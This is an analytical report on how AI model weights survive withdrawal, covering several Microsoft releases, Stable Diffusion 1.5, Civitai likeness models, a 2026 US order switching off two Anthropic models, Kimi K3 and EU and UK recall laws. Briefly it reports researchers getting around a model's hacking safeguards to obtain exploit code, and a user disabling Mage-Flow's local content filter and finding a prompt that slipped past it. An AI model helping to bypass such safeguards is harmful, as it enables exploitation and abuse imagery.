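Programs probably account for more of these downloads than people do, since a program may fetch the files again each time it starts on a new server. Hugging Face also counts "likes", which take a deliberate click. Runway's page had 11,200 likes shortly before its removal, and the copy had 886 in late 2025. Still, with millions of monthly downloads, the model remained in heavy use, and Thiel had wanted its distribution to end altogether. Runway could remove only its own page, and Hugging Face, which could have removed the copy, kept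 hosting it.

### A missed safety test

WizardLM-2 was online for the shortest time. A team at Microsoft's research group in Beijing released it in mid-April 2024 and removed it a few hours later. Slashdot's *Microsoft Takes Down AI Model Published by Beijing-Based Researchers* (2024) quotes a report by the technology news site The Information that the team had "accidentally missed" a required safety test. Microsoft's Deployment Safety Board must approve every model before publication and checks for abilities such as producing violent or disturbing content.

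The largest version has 141 billion weights, or about 282 gigabytes at two bytes each. Despite its size, several people downloaded the model before Microsoft deleted it and then posted it again. One copy, the user alpindale's *WizardLM-2-8x22B* on Hugging Face, dates from 16 April, the day after the release date in Microsoft's description of the model. 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test* concluded within about a week that nobody could effectively remove it from the internet.

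The withdrawal also drew attention to the model. OctoAI, a company that rented out access to AI models, had begun hosting WizardLM-2 just before Microsoft removed it. OctoAI's *Toxicity test results for WizardLM-2 8x22B* describes a surge of interest from Reddit users, who presumed the model was toxic.

OctoAI then had the testing company Vijil run the kind of check Microsoft's team had missed. Vijil sent WizardLM-2 and other models 9,900 prompts, most of them meant to provoke insults, threats, profanity or sexual content, and used another model to judge the answers. WizardLM-2 scored 98.33 out of 100, compared with 89.46 for Mixtral-8x22B, the model Microsoft had made it from. On prompts meant to provoke insults, WizardLM-2 passed 96.5 percent of the time, compared with 75.6 percent for Mixtral. It did worse than Mixtral only on a set of 50 adversarial prompts, where it failed two.

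Both companies had something to sell, and Microsoft's board examines more than offensive language. But if the scores are roughly right, Microsoft withdrew a model that was less toxic than the one it was built from, which the French company Mistral AI continued to offer. Even if every copy of WizardLM-2 had been recalled, Mixtral would still have posed at least as much danger by this measure.

The developers promised to run the missing test and release the model again, according to teiss' *Microsoft pulls WizardLM 2 AI model due to missed toxicity testing*, but they do not appear to have done so. Around the end of 2024, the WizardLM Team account on Hugging Face listed ten models, none updated since January of that year, three months before WizardLM-2 came out. People who wanted the model had to rely on the copies, which nobody had checked on Microsoft's behalf.

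### A condition that Microsoft could not meet

VibeVoice turns a script into a spoken conversation of up to 90 minutes, with as many as four speakers. It can also imitate a particular person's voice from a short recording. Microsoft published a version with 1.5 billion weights on 25 August 2025 and a larger one, VibeVoice-Large, the next day.

In a notice dated 5 September, Microsoft (2025) said it had found people using the tool "in ways inconsistent with the stated intent", but gave no examples. It had therefore disabled the project's GitHub page "until we are confident that out-of-scope use is no longer possible". Its rules for the model excluded live deepfakes and impersonating people without their recorded consent.

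Microsoft could have met this condition for a new model that could not imitate voices, but not for the copies people had already downloaded. The original wording was still on the page in December 2025. The company later rewrote the notice but kept its date. The new text, in Microsoft's *VibeVoice* (2025), no longer mentions bringing back the speech-generation code, only that the company has removed it.

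The withdrawal was also incomplete. *VibeVoice-TTS*, a copy of Microsoft's documentation, marks VibeVoice-Large as "Disabled" but still links to the smaller model. In July 2026, Microsoft's *VibeVoice* collection on Hugging Face showed 35,100 downloads of the smaller model in the previous month. Both versions can imitate a voice from a recording, according to AEmotion Studio's *VibeVoice*, which accompanies copies made for the studio's software. Anyone could therefore still get a voice-imitating model from Microsoft and needed volunteers only for the missing code.

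Volunteers at vibevoice-community (2025) quickly put the code back on GitHub and added programs for training the model further, which help users adapt it to a new voice or language. The leading public version after the withdrawal could therefore do more than the one that had worried Microsoft.

Accounts differ on whether the copies came before or after the removal. AEmotion Studio writes that a user called aoi-ot uploaded the main copy of VibeVoice-Large on 4 September, one day before Microsoft removed the original. In its log, vibevoice-community also dates its backup to 4 September, but says Microsoft had already deleted the code and the models. By this account, Microsoft restored the page the next day with the notice but without the code.

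The second account is more likely, because it explains why the notice is dated later than the backup. AEmotion Studio probably mistook the date of the notice for the date of the removal. If so, aoi-ot posted the files after they were removed, from a copy that somebody had saved earlier. About eight days after the upload, aoi-ot's account showed 18,200 downloads of VibeVoice-Large.

The episode did change what Microsoft released next. In December 2025, it published a smaller speech model, VibeVoice-Realtime, which comes with ready-made voices in a processed form, partly to reduce the risk of deepfakes. Users who want a different voice have to contact Microsoft. AEmotion Studio counts 25 voices and notes that the company has not published the component needed to make more. Although this model makes it difficult to imitate voices, it had 649,000 downloads a month in July 2026, more than 18 times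 as many as the older model that Microsoft still offered. The two do different jobs, so the figures don't prove that people gave up imitating voices.

### Mage-Flow, removed without explanation

Microsoft released Mage-Flow on 22 July 2026 in six variants, three for generating images and three for editing them. The model has about 4 billion weights, few enough to run on a powerful home graphics card. ComfyUI Wiki's *Mage-Flow* (2026) describes it as competitive with much larger models.

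About eight days later, the models were gone from Hugging Face. M-vdBerg, in *Mage-Flow*, gives a date "on/around" 30 July, but it is unclear whether this is when the models were removed or when M-vdBerg downloaded them. Microsoft does not appear to have given a reason or restored the models. M-vdBerg's instructions still send users to Microsoft's GitHub page for the code to run them, so Microsoft seems to have withdrawn the weights but left the code up.

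Microsoft may have removed the model because of a complaint on the original page, headed *Content filter is utterly broken*. The writer had asked for a picture of a woman in a low-cut dress, and the filter blocked the request as sexual. The writer then deleted the second half of the description, including the dress, and the model produced a naked woman. The filter ran on the user's own computer, so the writer could disable it in the code. With the filter off, the full description produced an ordinary picture of a woman in a dress. A company might well withdraw a model over a fault like this, but nothing from Microsoft links the complaint to the removal.

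Copies were already online when the models disappeared. SceneWorks's *Mage-Flow*, posted within days of the release, was a full copy of 17.5 gigabytes. Comfy Org's *Mage-Flow* offered the weights in a format for ComfyUI, a popular program for running image models. About a month after the removal, Comfy Org's documentation still listed Mage-Flow as a model that ComfyUI supports.

### Models of real people on Civitai

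Runway and Microsoft each removed models they had published themselves. In 2025, Civitai, a site for sharing image models, instead took down thousands that its users had uploaded. The models reproduced the likenesses of real people, and 404 Media had shown that people used the site to make pornography of others without their consent. Civitai announced a ban on such models in May, under pressure from its payment processors.

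The announcement gave uploaders a short period before the models were removed. Users organised an archive on the chat service Discord, downloaded the models and moved them to Hugging Face. In *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*, 404 Media counted more than 5,000 there.

Advance notice probably mattered more here than it would have for WizardLM-2, which survived without any. Many people download a famous company's new model in its first hours, so someone almost certainly has a copy. A model of one little-known person may have only a handful of users, and if Civitai had deleted it without warning, perhaps none of them would have kept the file and reposted it. The notice gave volunteers time to save models they had no personal interest in.

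The takedown could also have done more good than withdrawing a general model. If Mage-Flow vanished, its users could switch to another image generator, but to replace a model of one person, somebody would have to collect pictures of that person and train a new one. The move to Hugging Face undid much of this benefit for the people depicted.

### Who keeps copies, and why

The volunteers on Discord set out to save models from deletion, but many other copies were made for everyday reasons and can also survive a withdrawal. Comfy Org converted Mage-Flow to run in ComfyUI. AEmotion Studio keeps several VibeVoice models together so that its own program can find them. *VibeVoice 7B GGUF*, from the user cstr, offers VibeVoice-Large at reduced precision for smaller computers and had 1,890 downloads in a month of 2026.

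Some developers copied a model's code for the same reason. The makers of the ComfyUI add-on *VibeVoice ComfyUI* put Microsoft's deleted code in their own project so that it would keep working. They cited the MIT licence as permission.

Other users make archives on purpose. Around the time Runway removed Stable Diffusion 1.5, hyliu uploaded a single 15.2-gigabyte file, named after the company, to *sd1.5backup*. ZXC172 describes the copy in *Stable Diffusion v1.5* as an archive and notes that the model is several generations out of date. By August 2026, flishh was offering another copy in *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card*.

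Several archivists invite objections. M-vdBerg promises to delete the copy of Mage-Flow if someone with rights to it asks. On the page for *VibeVoice 7B*, the archivist argues that the licence permits the upload and gives the address for copyright complaints. Microsoft could have emailed to ask for the copies to be removed, but there is no sign that it did. It may have held back on legal advice, since it had given everyone permission to share the files. Because Microsoft apparently didn't ask, we can learn little from these cases about how many copies would survive if a publisher asked each host to remove them.

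The four models are also an unrepresentative sample. They came from well-known companies, and journalists and users noticed when they disappeared. If a small developer posted a model and deleted it before anyone had downloaded it, there would be no copies and probably no news story. Publishers may succeed in withdrawing models more often than these cases suggest, but mainly when few people wanted the model.

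### What changed for users

Withdrawal made a model harder to find, at least for people who went to the original address. In 2025, aki0327 posted *runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5 returns 404* on Hugging Face's forum, asking for help downloading Stable Diffusion 1.5. The user had met an error page and assumed there was a problem with accepting the licence. Somebody replied with the address of the identical copy. Having to post on a forum and wait for a reply might be enough to put off someone with only a passing interest.

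Runway's withdrawal also broke software that fetched the weights from the company's page, until someone changed the address. ComfyUI avoided this problem with Mage-Flow because Comfy Org had its own copy. A withdrawal can therefore disable a program by default only if the program's developers relied on the publisher's copy. WizardLM-2 was also in the library of Ollama, a program for running models on a personal computer, according to the OSAI Index (2025).

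A withdrawal may also signal to companies that the publisher no longer stands behind a model. The hosting companies in these cases mostly ignored that signal. DeepInfra still listed Stable Diffusion 1.5 in 2025, under Runway's name. In October 2026, OpenRouter's *WizardLM-2 8x22B* (2024) still advertised Microsoft's model at $0.62 per million tokens (words or parts of words). Other firms may have decided against using a withdrawn model, but such decisions leave no public trace.

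Download counts can't show how much use the withdrawals prevented, because there are no comparable figures for the originals just before they were withdrawn. *WizardLM 2 8x22B*, alpindale's copy of WizardLM-2, had 9,808 downloads in a month of mid-2026, a small number for a model that Microsoft had presented as a rival to the best closed ones. But the model was more than two years old by then, and people would have moved on to newer ones even if Microsoft had left it up.

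People who still use a withdrawn model have a harder time checking that their copy is genuine. When LLaMA leaked, an engineer with the official files could confirm that the leaked ones matched. M-vdBerg publishes fingerprints of the Mage-Flow files, but the line for Microsoft's version number still contains the template's placeholder text, and Hugging Face has no official copy to compare them with. A cautious user could compare M-vdBerg's files with SceneWorks's, since two strangers are unlikely to have made the same secret change.

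## One model withdrawn, another published: June to November 2026

When Microsoft and Runway removed their models, people who had downloaded the files could keep using them. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic switched off two closed models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, under an order from the US government. Their users had no copies of the files, so they all lost access at once. Six weeks later, the Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3, which was nearly as capable, and nobody could switch that model off for all its users.

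### The order of 12 June

Anthropic had released both models three days earlier. They were the same underlying model with different safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of organisations that used it to find and fix security holes in software. Fable 5 was for the general public and had extra safeguards against people who wanted help with hacking.

Researchers at Amazon then found a way around part of that protection. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the finding to the government (Reddie, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, 2026).

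Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, responded with a letter to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026). Lutnick's stated reason was that military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere might use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

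American export law can treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country. The order therefore covered a French user in Paris, a French student in Chicago and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Americans could legally have kept using both models.

The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). *License to Model* (2026), by the international law firm HSF Kramer, gives the deadline as 90 minutes. Anthropic had no reliable way to check each user's nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone that evening.

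### Why the switch worked

People who use a closed model receive its answers but not its weights. Reddie points out that the weights of such models typically stay in the United States, and that users abroad can only access the models remotely.

Every request to Fable 5 went to Anthropic or to a cloud company it had authorised, such as Amazon or Google, so to withdraw the model, Anthropic only had to make the servers refuse requests. This cut off all the users, who numbered in the hundreds of millions by Anthropic's count, without anyone having to trace them.

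The legal procedure was just as short. Export rules let the Commerce Department tell a single company by letter that it needs a licence, and the requirement begins when the letter arrives. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026). By comparison, Meta had to send separate notices to each site that hosted LLaMA, and New York's ban on unblocked 3D printers may not start until 2029.

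Anthropic could easily turn the models back on because it still had the weights. On 26 June, Lutnick exempted a list of organisations and their foreign employees, allowing them to use Mythos 5 again, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The list included more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). Anthropic could follow this narrower order without shutting out everyone else, because checking whether a customer is on a list is much simpler than checking the public's passports.

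On 30 June, Lutnick withdrew the controls altogether, as Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports. Fable 5 returned the next day. While it was off, Anthropic had trained a classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests, to recognise the technique in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks that technique more than 99 percent of the time, though it also stops more harmless requests from programmers. Everyone who returned to Fable 5 got the new classifier, whether or not they wanted it.

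### What the order did and did not remove

Anthropic objected to "recalling a commercial model" over a minor flaw. By the food agency's definitions, the action was a withdrawal, because users had nothing to send back. Withdrawing a model has the same effect as recalling it when no one else has a copy. Users kept only the answers and code they had already received.

Anthropic tested whether other models had the ability that worried the government. It found that many less capable models could also identify the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. Every model it tested, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could also write the code that exploited one of them. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but it named the models, so a sceptic could repeat the test. It also says that government researchers found both the old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong.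 If Anthropic is right, the order kept people from using Fable 5 for something they could do with several other models.

Mythos 5 was harder to replace. Anthropic describes it as better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than any other model at the time, so switching it off left both potential attackers and people repairing software without a rare ability for two weeks or more. The European Union had spent weeks negotiating for access to Mythos and lost it within days of Anthropic's offer, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

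It is also uncertain whether the Commerce Department had the power to issue the order. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that in 2009, 2011 and 2014 the department had advised companies that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Congress was considering a bill to bring remote access under export control, which suggests that its sponsors thought existing law did not cover it. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, and the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) raised questions from Congress on 18 June. Lutnick withdrew the controls less than two weeks later, before the legal argument had progressed far.

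### Kimi K3

Moonshot AI introduced Kimi K3 on 16 July as a service on its own website and apps. Its launch announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), promised the full weights by 27 July. Until then, outside developers could not inspect the model, modify it or run it themselves, as Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) pointed out.

For eleven days, K3 was a closed model. Moonshot could have switched it off, as Anthropic had done with its own model, or cancelled the release of the weights. Anyone who wanted to prevent publication could see the deadline, because Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* (2026), a page on Hugging Face, showed a countdown. The US government had ordered Anthropic to stop, but it could not simply order a company in China to do the same.

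The weights came out on 27 July, as promised. The model has 2.8 trillion of them and uses 104 billion at a time, according to Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*. Willison's *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (2026) puts the download at 1.56 terabytes.

Moonshot acknowledged that K3 was weaker overall than Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but said it beat the other models in its tests. The testing firm Artificial Analysis judged K3 comparable to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, according to Outlook Business' *China's Moonshot Seeks Revenue-Sharing Deals With US Tech Giants*. Anthropic had listed both models among the systems that could find the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. The ability that had led to the order against Fable 5 was therefore probably available by the end of July in files anyone could keep.

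The licence gives Moonshot little power to withdraw the rights it has granted. The text on Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* page lets anyone use, copy, modify, distribute and sell the software, which expressly includes the weights. It contains no statement that these rights are irrevocable, so Moonshot might argue that it can cancel them, as a few people have argued about version 2 of the GPL. But the licence has no termination clause and does not require users to delete the files, so Moonshot lacks even the limited power that Meta has against people who break the Llama licence.

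The main restrictions apply to large businesses, so Moonshot kept some control over who profits from K3 as a service but very little over who has the model. A company that sells access to language models and earns more than $20 million a year, counting its affiliates, needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before it uses K3 commercially. Interconnected's *Kimi's Tightrope* calls the threshold "comically low" because almost every cloud platform that resells models exceeds it. Very large products must also display the name Kimi K3. Neither condition applies to a company that runs the model only for its own staff.

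### What Washington considered

K3 alarmed American officials, who considered several responses. Amodei mentions reports that some wanted to ban US companies from using Chinese open-weight models. Lawfare, a magazine on law and national security, describes a debate over making companies liable for hosting such models and quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying sanctions were "on the table". Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* reports that the sanctions would target Chinese laboratories that officials accused of distillation, or training a model on the answers of a more advanced one.

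None of these measures would recall K3. A ban on use would restrict American businesses, which mostly obey the law, but leave downloaded copies in place. Liability for hosts would lead to takedowns in the United States, though people could still download K3 from a site abroad. Sanctions could hurt Moonshot's business and discourage it from publishing the next model, but other people already had K3's weights and no longer needed Moonshot to use them.

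### The arguments over open weights

On 24 July, three days before the weights came out, American technology companies published a letter defending open models. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) contains the letter and lists its signatories, including Nvidia and Meta. Google and OpenAI, which mainly sell access to closed models, added their names over the following weekend.

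The letter concedes that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. It still argues that prohibition would be a mistake, because attackers already use advanced AI and defenders need models of similar ability to find and fix weaknesses first. It adds that outsiders can examine an open model for faults, and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure.

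In June, security teams that relied on Mythos 5 lost it overnight because of a fault in the safeguards of a different product. A team running an open model on its own machines would have kept working.

The argument about finding faults is weaker. It comes from open-source software, where a user who learns of a bug has good reason to install the fix, but someone who downloaded a model to misuse it has no reason to install a safer version. Microsoft's own removal of Mage-Flow, about six days after the letter, also illustrates the difficulty, because strangers' copies stayed online.

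Hugging Face, GitHub and Cloudflare, whose services people had used to share LLaMA in 2023, also signed. A government that wanted K3 taken down would have needed these companies' cooperation, or a law to compel it, and they had just asked that there be no sweeping restrictions.

Anthropic did not sign the letter. In the company's 27 July statement, Amodei agreed with the letter's claim that open models widen access and strengthen competition, but he doubted that they always help defenders more than attackers. In biology, for example, he feared that a capable model might help somebody quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while protecting the public would take years even in the best case.

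Amodei nevertheless opposed a ban, because the likely attackers "are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". A ban would mainly protect American AI companies from competition. White House adviser David Sacks had accused Anthropic of using safety concerns to defend its business, so Amodei had reason to distance himself from the idea. But the argument does not depend on his motives. In *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*, MacCarthy (2026) also prefers mandatory safety testing for all models, wherever they come from.

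Because nobody can withdraw weights after release, Amodei wants developers to test every sufficiently capable model first. The two sides disagree mainly about whether a government should be able to hold a model back, and less about the facts of release. Tests could settle part of that dispute by measuring what a model can help an attacker do. They would be less useful for predicting whether defenders would make better use of the model than attackers, because that also depends on how quickly hospitals, companies and governments act.

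The plan also needs somebody with authority over each publisher. An American testing law would not have covered Moonshot's decision to post K3 from China. Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global and would need the Chinese government's agreement, which he thinks is possible because biological weapons threaten China too. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) reports that China already requires companies to pass a security assessment before they offer a generative AI service to the public, and that more than 700 models had completed the associated filing by the end of 2025. China therefore already has a process for checks before release, although a filing system for public services differs from a test for dangerous abilities in files that anyone can download.

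### The value of a model nobody can switch off

Graylin and Rosenwasser regard the power to switch off a model as a danger to its users. They argue that once the US government had shown that access to Fable 5 could end overnight, foreign governments and companies had good reason to look for alternatives, and that Chinese open-weight models were the easiest to get.

They note that the day after Anthropic shut off its models, Z.AI released GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence and advertised it as a model without borders. A day later the city government of Rio de Janeiro published its own model, built on one from the Chinese company Alibaba. The Japanese company Sakana promoted a model as free from the risk of export controls, and even the American defence contractor Palantir advised customers to use open weights to "control their fate".

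Graylin and Rosenwasser describe the model releases as responses to the order. Z.AI cannot have trained a model overnight, so the order could have affected little more than the timing and advertising. Customers had also been moving to Chinese models for other reasons, including price. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that these models' share of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, grew from under 2 percent in late 2024 to a majority in 2026.

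The underlying argument holds without that evidence. K3 could not be withdrawn from a hospital or a foreign ministry, for the same reason that it could not be withdrawn from a criminal. Bove notes that even after the truce, investors in Anthropic had to consider the risk that the government would turn the company's models off again. A customer who cannot tolerate an interruption may reasonably accept a slightly weaker model that it can keep a copy of.

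This protection is strongest for organisations that run the model on their own machines. Someone who uses K3 through an American cloud company could lose access, because the US government can order that company to stop offering it. That customer is allowed to download the weights and run them elsewhere, but would have to find another host or buy the equipment.

### Controlling what the copies run on

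Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, but that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. A chokepoint is something that many people need and only a few suppliers can provide. Weights stop being a chokepoint once anyone can copy them, but advanced chips can still be one because they are hard to make.

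In January 2025 the US Commerce Department announced an export licence requirement for the weights of closed models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations but exempted open-weight models, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. Reddie explains that nobody can practically contain weights once they are published. The Trump administration later chose not to enforce even the rule on closed weights. Export controls on chips continued, and they affect open models both when a developer trains one and when somebody runs it.

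K3 needs a lot of equipment both to train and to run. Moonshot recommends running it on connected systems of at least 64 accelerators, the specialised chips that do the calculations. But a company does not have to own the chips. It can rent time in a data centre abroad, send its data and programs over the internet, and download the finished weights.

The remote-access bill that Congress was considering in June could restrict this kind of renting. According to Mayer Brown, it would let the Commerce Department regulate remote access to any item under its export rules, which already cover advanced chips.

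Chip controls mainly affect companies like Moonshot that want to train their next model. The controls may delay or weaken a successor to K3, but they do much less to keep people from using K3 itself, because running a copy for a few people takes much less computing than training a new model.

People disagree about how much such delays are worth. Graylin and Rosenwasser say that the gap between American and Chinese models narrowed during three years of chip controls, and that the controls pushed China to build cheaper models and give them away. Amodei replies that China cannot overtake the United States without American chips, and that distillation explains part of its progress. The gap might have narrowed faster without the controls, so its narrowing does not prove that they failed. Amodei also describes smuggling of American chips as rampant, which suggests that Chinese companies could not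 get enough of them legally. Just Security takes a middle position, that export controls may gain time but cannot determine who leads in AI once open models spread around the world.

The controls miss smuggled chips and Chinese companies that have enough chips at home. Moonshot chose a number format for K3 that works on a broad range of hardware. The Chinese government also wants the country's laboratories to rely on Chinese chips. When Washington approved limited exports of the H200, a more powerful American chip, Beijing discouraged the laboratories from buying it, according to Graylin and Rosenwasser.

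Chip controls aimed at China also don't stop people elsewhere who already have K3 from using it. A criminal gang in Europe can rent a server, and its work may look like any other customer's to the data centre. Amodei supports chip controls chiefly to keep authoritarian governments from building the most powerful models. The controls help against private misuse only indirectly, by making it harder to train dangerous models.

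Cloud companies might be a better chokepoint for K3 as it stands. Analysts cited by Outlook Business expected few users to run such a large model on their own equipment, and Moonshot was negotiating to share revenue with the big American cloud companies. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) recommends dropping export controls that don't achieve their aims and paying more attention to the firms that provide access to models. Those firms can watch for misuse and close a customer's account, much as Anthropic can with Fable 5.

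Ordering a few American cloud providers to stop offering K3 could cut off their customers within hours. Some customers would switch to a host in another country, and organisations with their own accelerators would be unaffected. The order would therefore stop a small company or a hobbyist more easily than a foreign army, although fear of foreign military intelligence was the stated reason for switching off Fable 5.

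## Laws that order a recall or forbid possession

The US government used export rules to get Fable 5 switched off. The European Union's AI Act explicitly lets the European Commission, the EU's executive body, tell a developer to recall a model. Other laws punish people for having or using a dangerous tool, wherever they got it.

### The EU's power to recall a model

The AI Act defines withdrawal and recall in terms close to those of the British food agency. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines a withdrawal as any measure that aims to keep an AI system in the supply chain from reaching the market. A recall is any measure that aims to return a system to its provider, take it out of service or disable it after deployers have received it. The provider is the developer, or whoever markets the system under their own name. Both definitions depend on a measure's aim, not its result, so a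 provider could carry out a recall in the legal sense while most copies survived.

Open weights fit these definitions badly. A deployer is anyone who uses a system under their own authority, except in a personal, non-professional activity, so a recall would cover a hospital that runs a model on its own servers but not a hobbyist with the same files at home. Supplying a system, whether free or paid, counts as making it available on the market only if it is done in the course of a commercial activity, so a volunteer's mirror might not count. Both definitions refer to AI systems, whereas the recall power applies to general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks. The Act does not define the terms separately for models, though a court would probably give them a similar meaning.

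*Article 93* allows the European Commission to request that a provider comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Before requesting that a provider reduce a risk, the Commission must evaluate the model and find serious, substantiated concern about a systemic risk, meaning a large-scale danger specific to the most advanced models. For a recall, the article requires only that the measure be necessary and appropriate, a condition that applies to all these requests.

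The Commission may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider offers commitments that address a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the case. Talks make sense for a model that stays on the developer's servers, but people could keep copying published weights during the talks.

A provider that ignores a request risks a fine. The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum at 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the maximum is €15 million for any provider with a turnover below €500 million. The provider can respond before the Commission decides, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

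The EU postponed other parts of the Act but kept 2 August 2026 as the starting date for the Commission's enforcement powers, according to the law firm Cooley. Moonshot had published Kimi K3's weights six days earlier. Providers that put a model on the market before 2 August 2025, as Meta did with Llama 3.1, have until 2 August 2027 to meet their duties, according to Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. The Commission does not appear to have ordered anyone to recall a model in the first four months after its powers began.

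An open-source licence does not protect a model from such an order. The European Commission's *Article 53* excuses open-source providers from two duties: keeping technical documentation for regulators and giving information to companies that build on the model. This exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk, which the Commission would have most reason to recall.

### What a recall order could achieve

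If the Commission told Moonshot to recall K3, Moonshot could delete K3's Hugging Face page within minutes, as Runway did with Stable Diffusion 1.5, and stop offering the model on its own website. Everyone who used K3 through Moonshot would lose access at once.

Moonshot could then write to the users it knows about. Large companies that sell access to K3 need a separate agreement with Moonshot, so it should have a list of them. Writing to them might achieve more than any other step, because few people can run such a large model themselves. But a company that runs K3 only for its own staff needs no agreement, so Moonshot may not know that such a company has the files.

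Takedown requests would be harder for Moonshot than for Meta. Meta could tell GitHub that people were sharing LLaMA without permission, but Moonshot gave everyone permission to distribute K3, so it could not honestly report copies as infringing. It could still ask people who host K3 to remove it, and some might agree.

Copies of the model would remain on private disks and on sites whose owners refused to remove it, and derivatives would remain too. Someone who publishes a fine-tuned version may also count as a provider, and the Commission could send that person a separate request, but only after finding them. A fine is also a weak threat against an anonymous uploader or a company with no business in Europe.

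The EU's guidance to developers focuses on the period before release. Özcan and colleagues note that its voluntary Code of Practice acknowledges that open weights are hard to monitor once released, and encourages developers to add safeguards and document risks beforehand. Tartaro's *Recall and Withdrawal of AI systems* adapts an international guide on recalling consumer products to AI, and treats a recall as a last resort.

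In US figures for 2014 to 2016, consumer-product recalls corrected only 65 percent of the products. Carmakers can write to owners, because every car has an identification number and must be registered, but a common estimate is that about a quarter of recalled cars in the United States never get the repair.

Those owners have good reason to cooperate, since the repair is free and a faulty airbag could kill them. Someone who deletes K3 gives up a useful tool and gets nothing in return, so fewer people would probably comply, even if Moonshot could write to all of them.

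### When having the file is a crime

A government can put pressure on people it cannot identify by making it a crime to have the file. Washington State did this in 2026 with digital instructions for gun parts. Britain's Crime and Policing Bill, as introduced in February 2025, took the same approach to AI tools for making child sexual abuse images. It made it an offence to make, adapt, possess, supply or offer to supply such a tool, with a maximum sentence of five years in prison. The definition covered anything made or adapted for creating these images, including programs and electronic information. A file of weights is electronic information, so the offence could apply even to someone who had no software to run it.

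A possession offence can deter people even if nobody finds every copy. Police who search a suspect's computer for another reason can charge them over a model they find there. A hosting company has a strong reason to delete the file once it learns the file is there, and few companies would openly rent out access. Anyone who wants a copy then has to find a stranger willing to admit to a crime. People who already have a copy gain a reason to delete it, which a recall letter does not give them. A careful person can still hide the file on an encrypted disk, but they take a risk each time they share it.

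The offence is based on purpose, so it also covers tools that do not exist yet. It applies to every model that somebody adapts for making abuse images, whoever publishes it. A recall order covers a particular model, so people can avoid it by fine-tuning that model and publishing the result under another name.

This works well for a model with only one use. Someone who fine-tunes an image generator to produce abuse images has made a tool that almost nobody except investigators and safety testers has a lawful reason to use. Stable Diffusion 1.5 can also produce such images, but its developers did not make it for that purpose, and most of its users presumably had lawful ones. If Parliament banned every model capable of producing abuse images, these users would be committing a crime if they kept a file they had downloaded legally. The police could not charge them all, and many users would probably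 ignore the law.

The narrower definition leaves out general models, which offenders can also use to make abuse images. Police can then charge an offender over the images, but not over the model. A ban on language models that could help someone design a virus would be even harder to write, because the same models also help people write letters and computer programs.

### The EU ban on nudification

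The EU banned supply and use instead. Its ban on "nudification" tools, which make sexual images of real people without their consent, took effect on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) quotes the new clauses, which forbid anyone to market such a system, put it into service or use it. The clauses also cover systems that generate child sexual abuse material, but they do not mention possession. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

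| Measure | Whom it covers | What it requires or forbids | Is it an offence just to have a copy? | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 93 | Providers of general-purpose models | Requires them to restrict, withdraw or recall a model on request | No | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| EU nudification ban | Providers and deployers | Forbids supplying the tools or using AI for this purpose | No | €35 million or 7% of turnover |
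| UK Crime and Policing Bill, as introduced | Anyone | Forbids making, adapting, possessing or supplying AI tools for child abuse images | Yes | Five years in prison |

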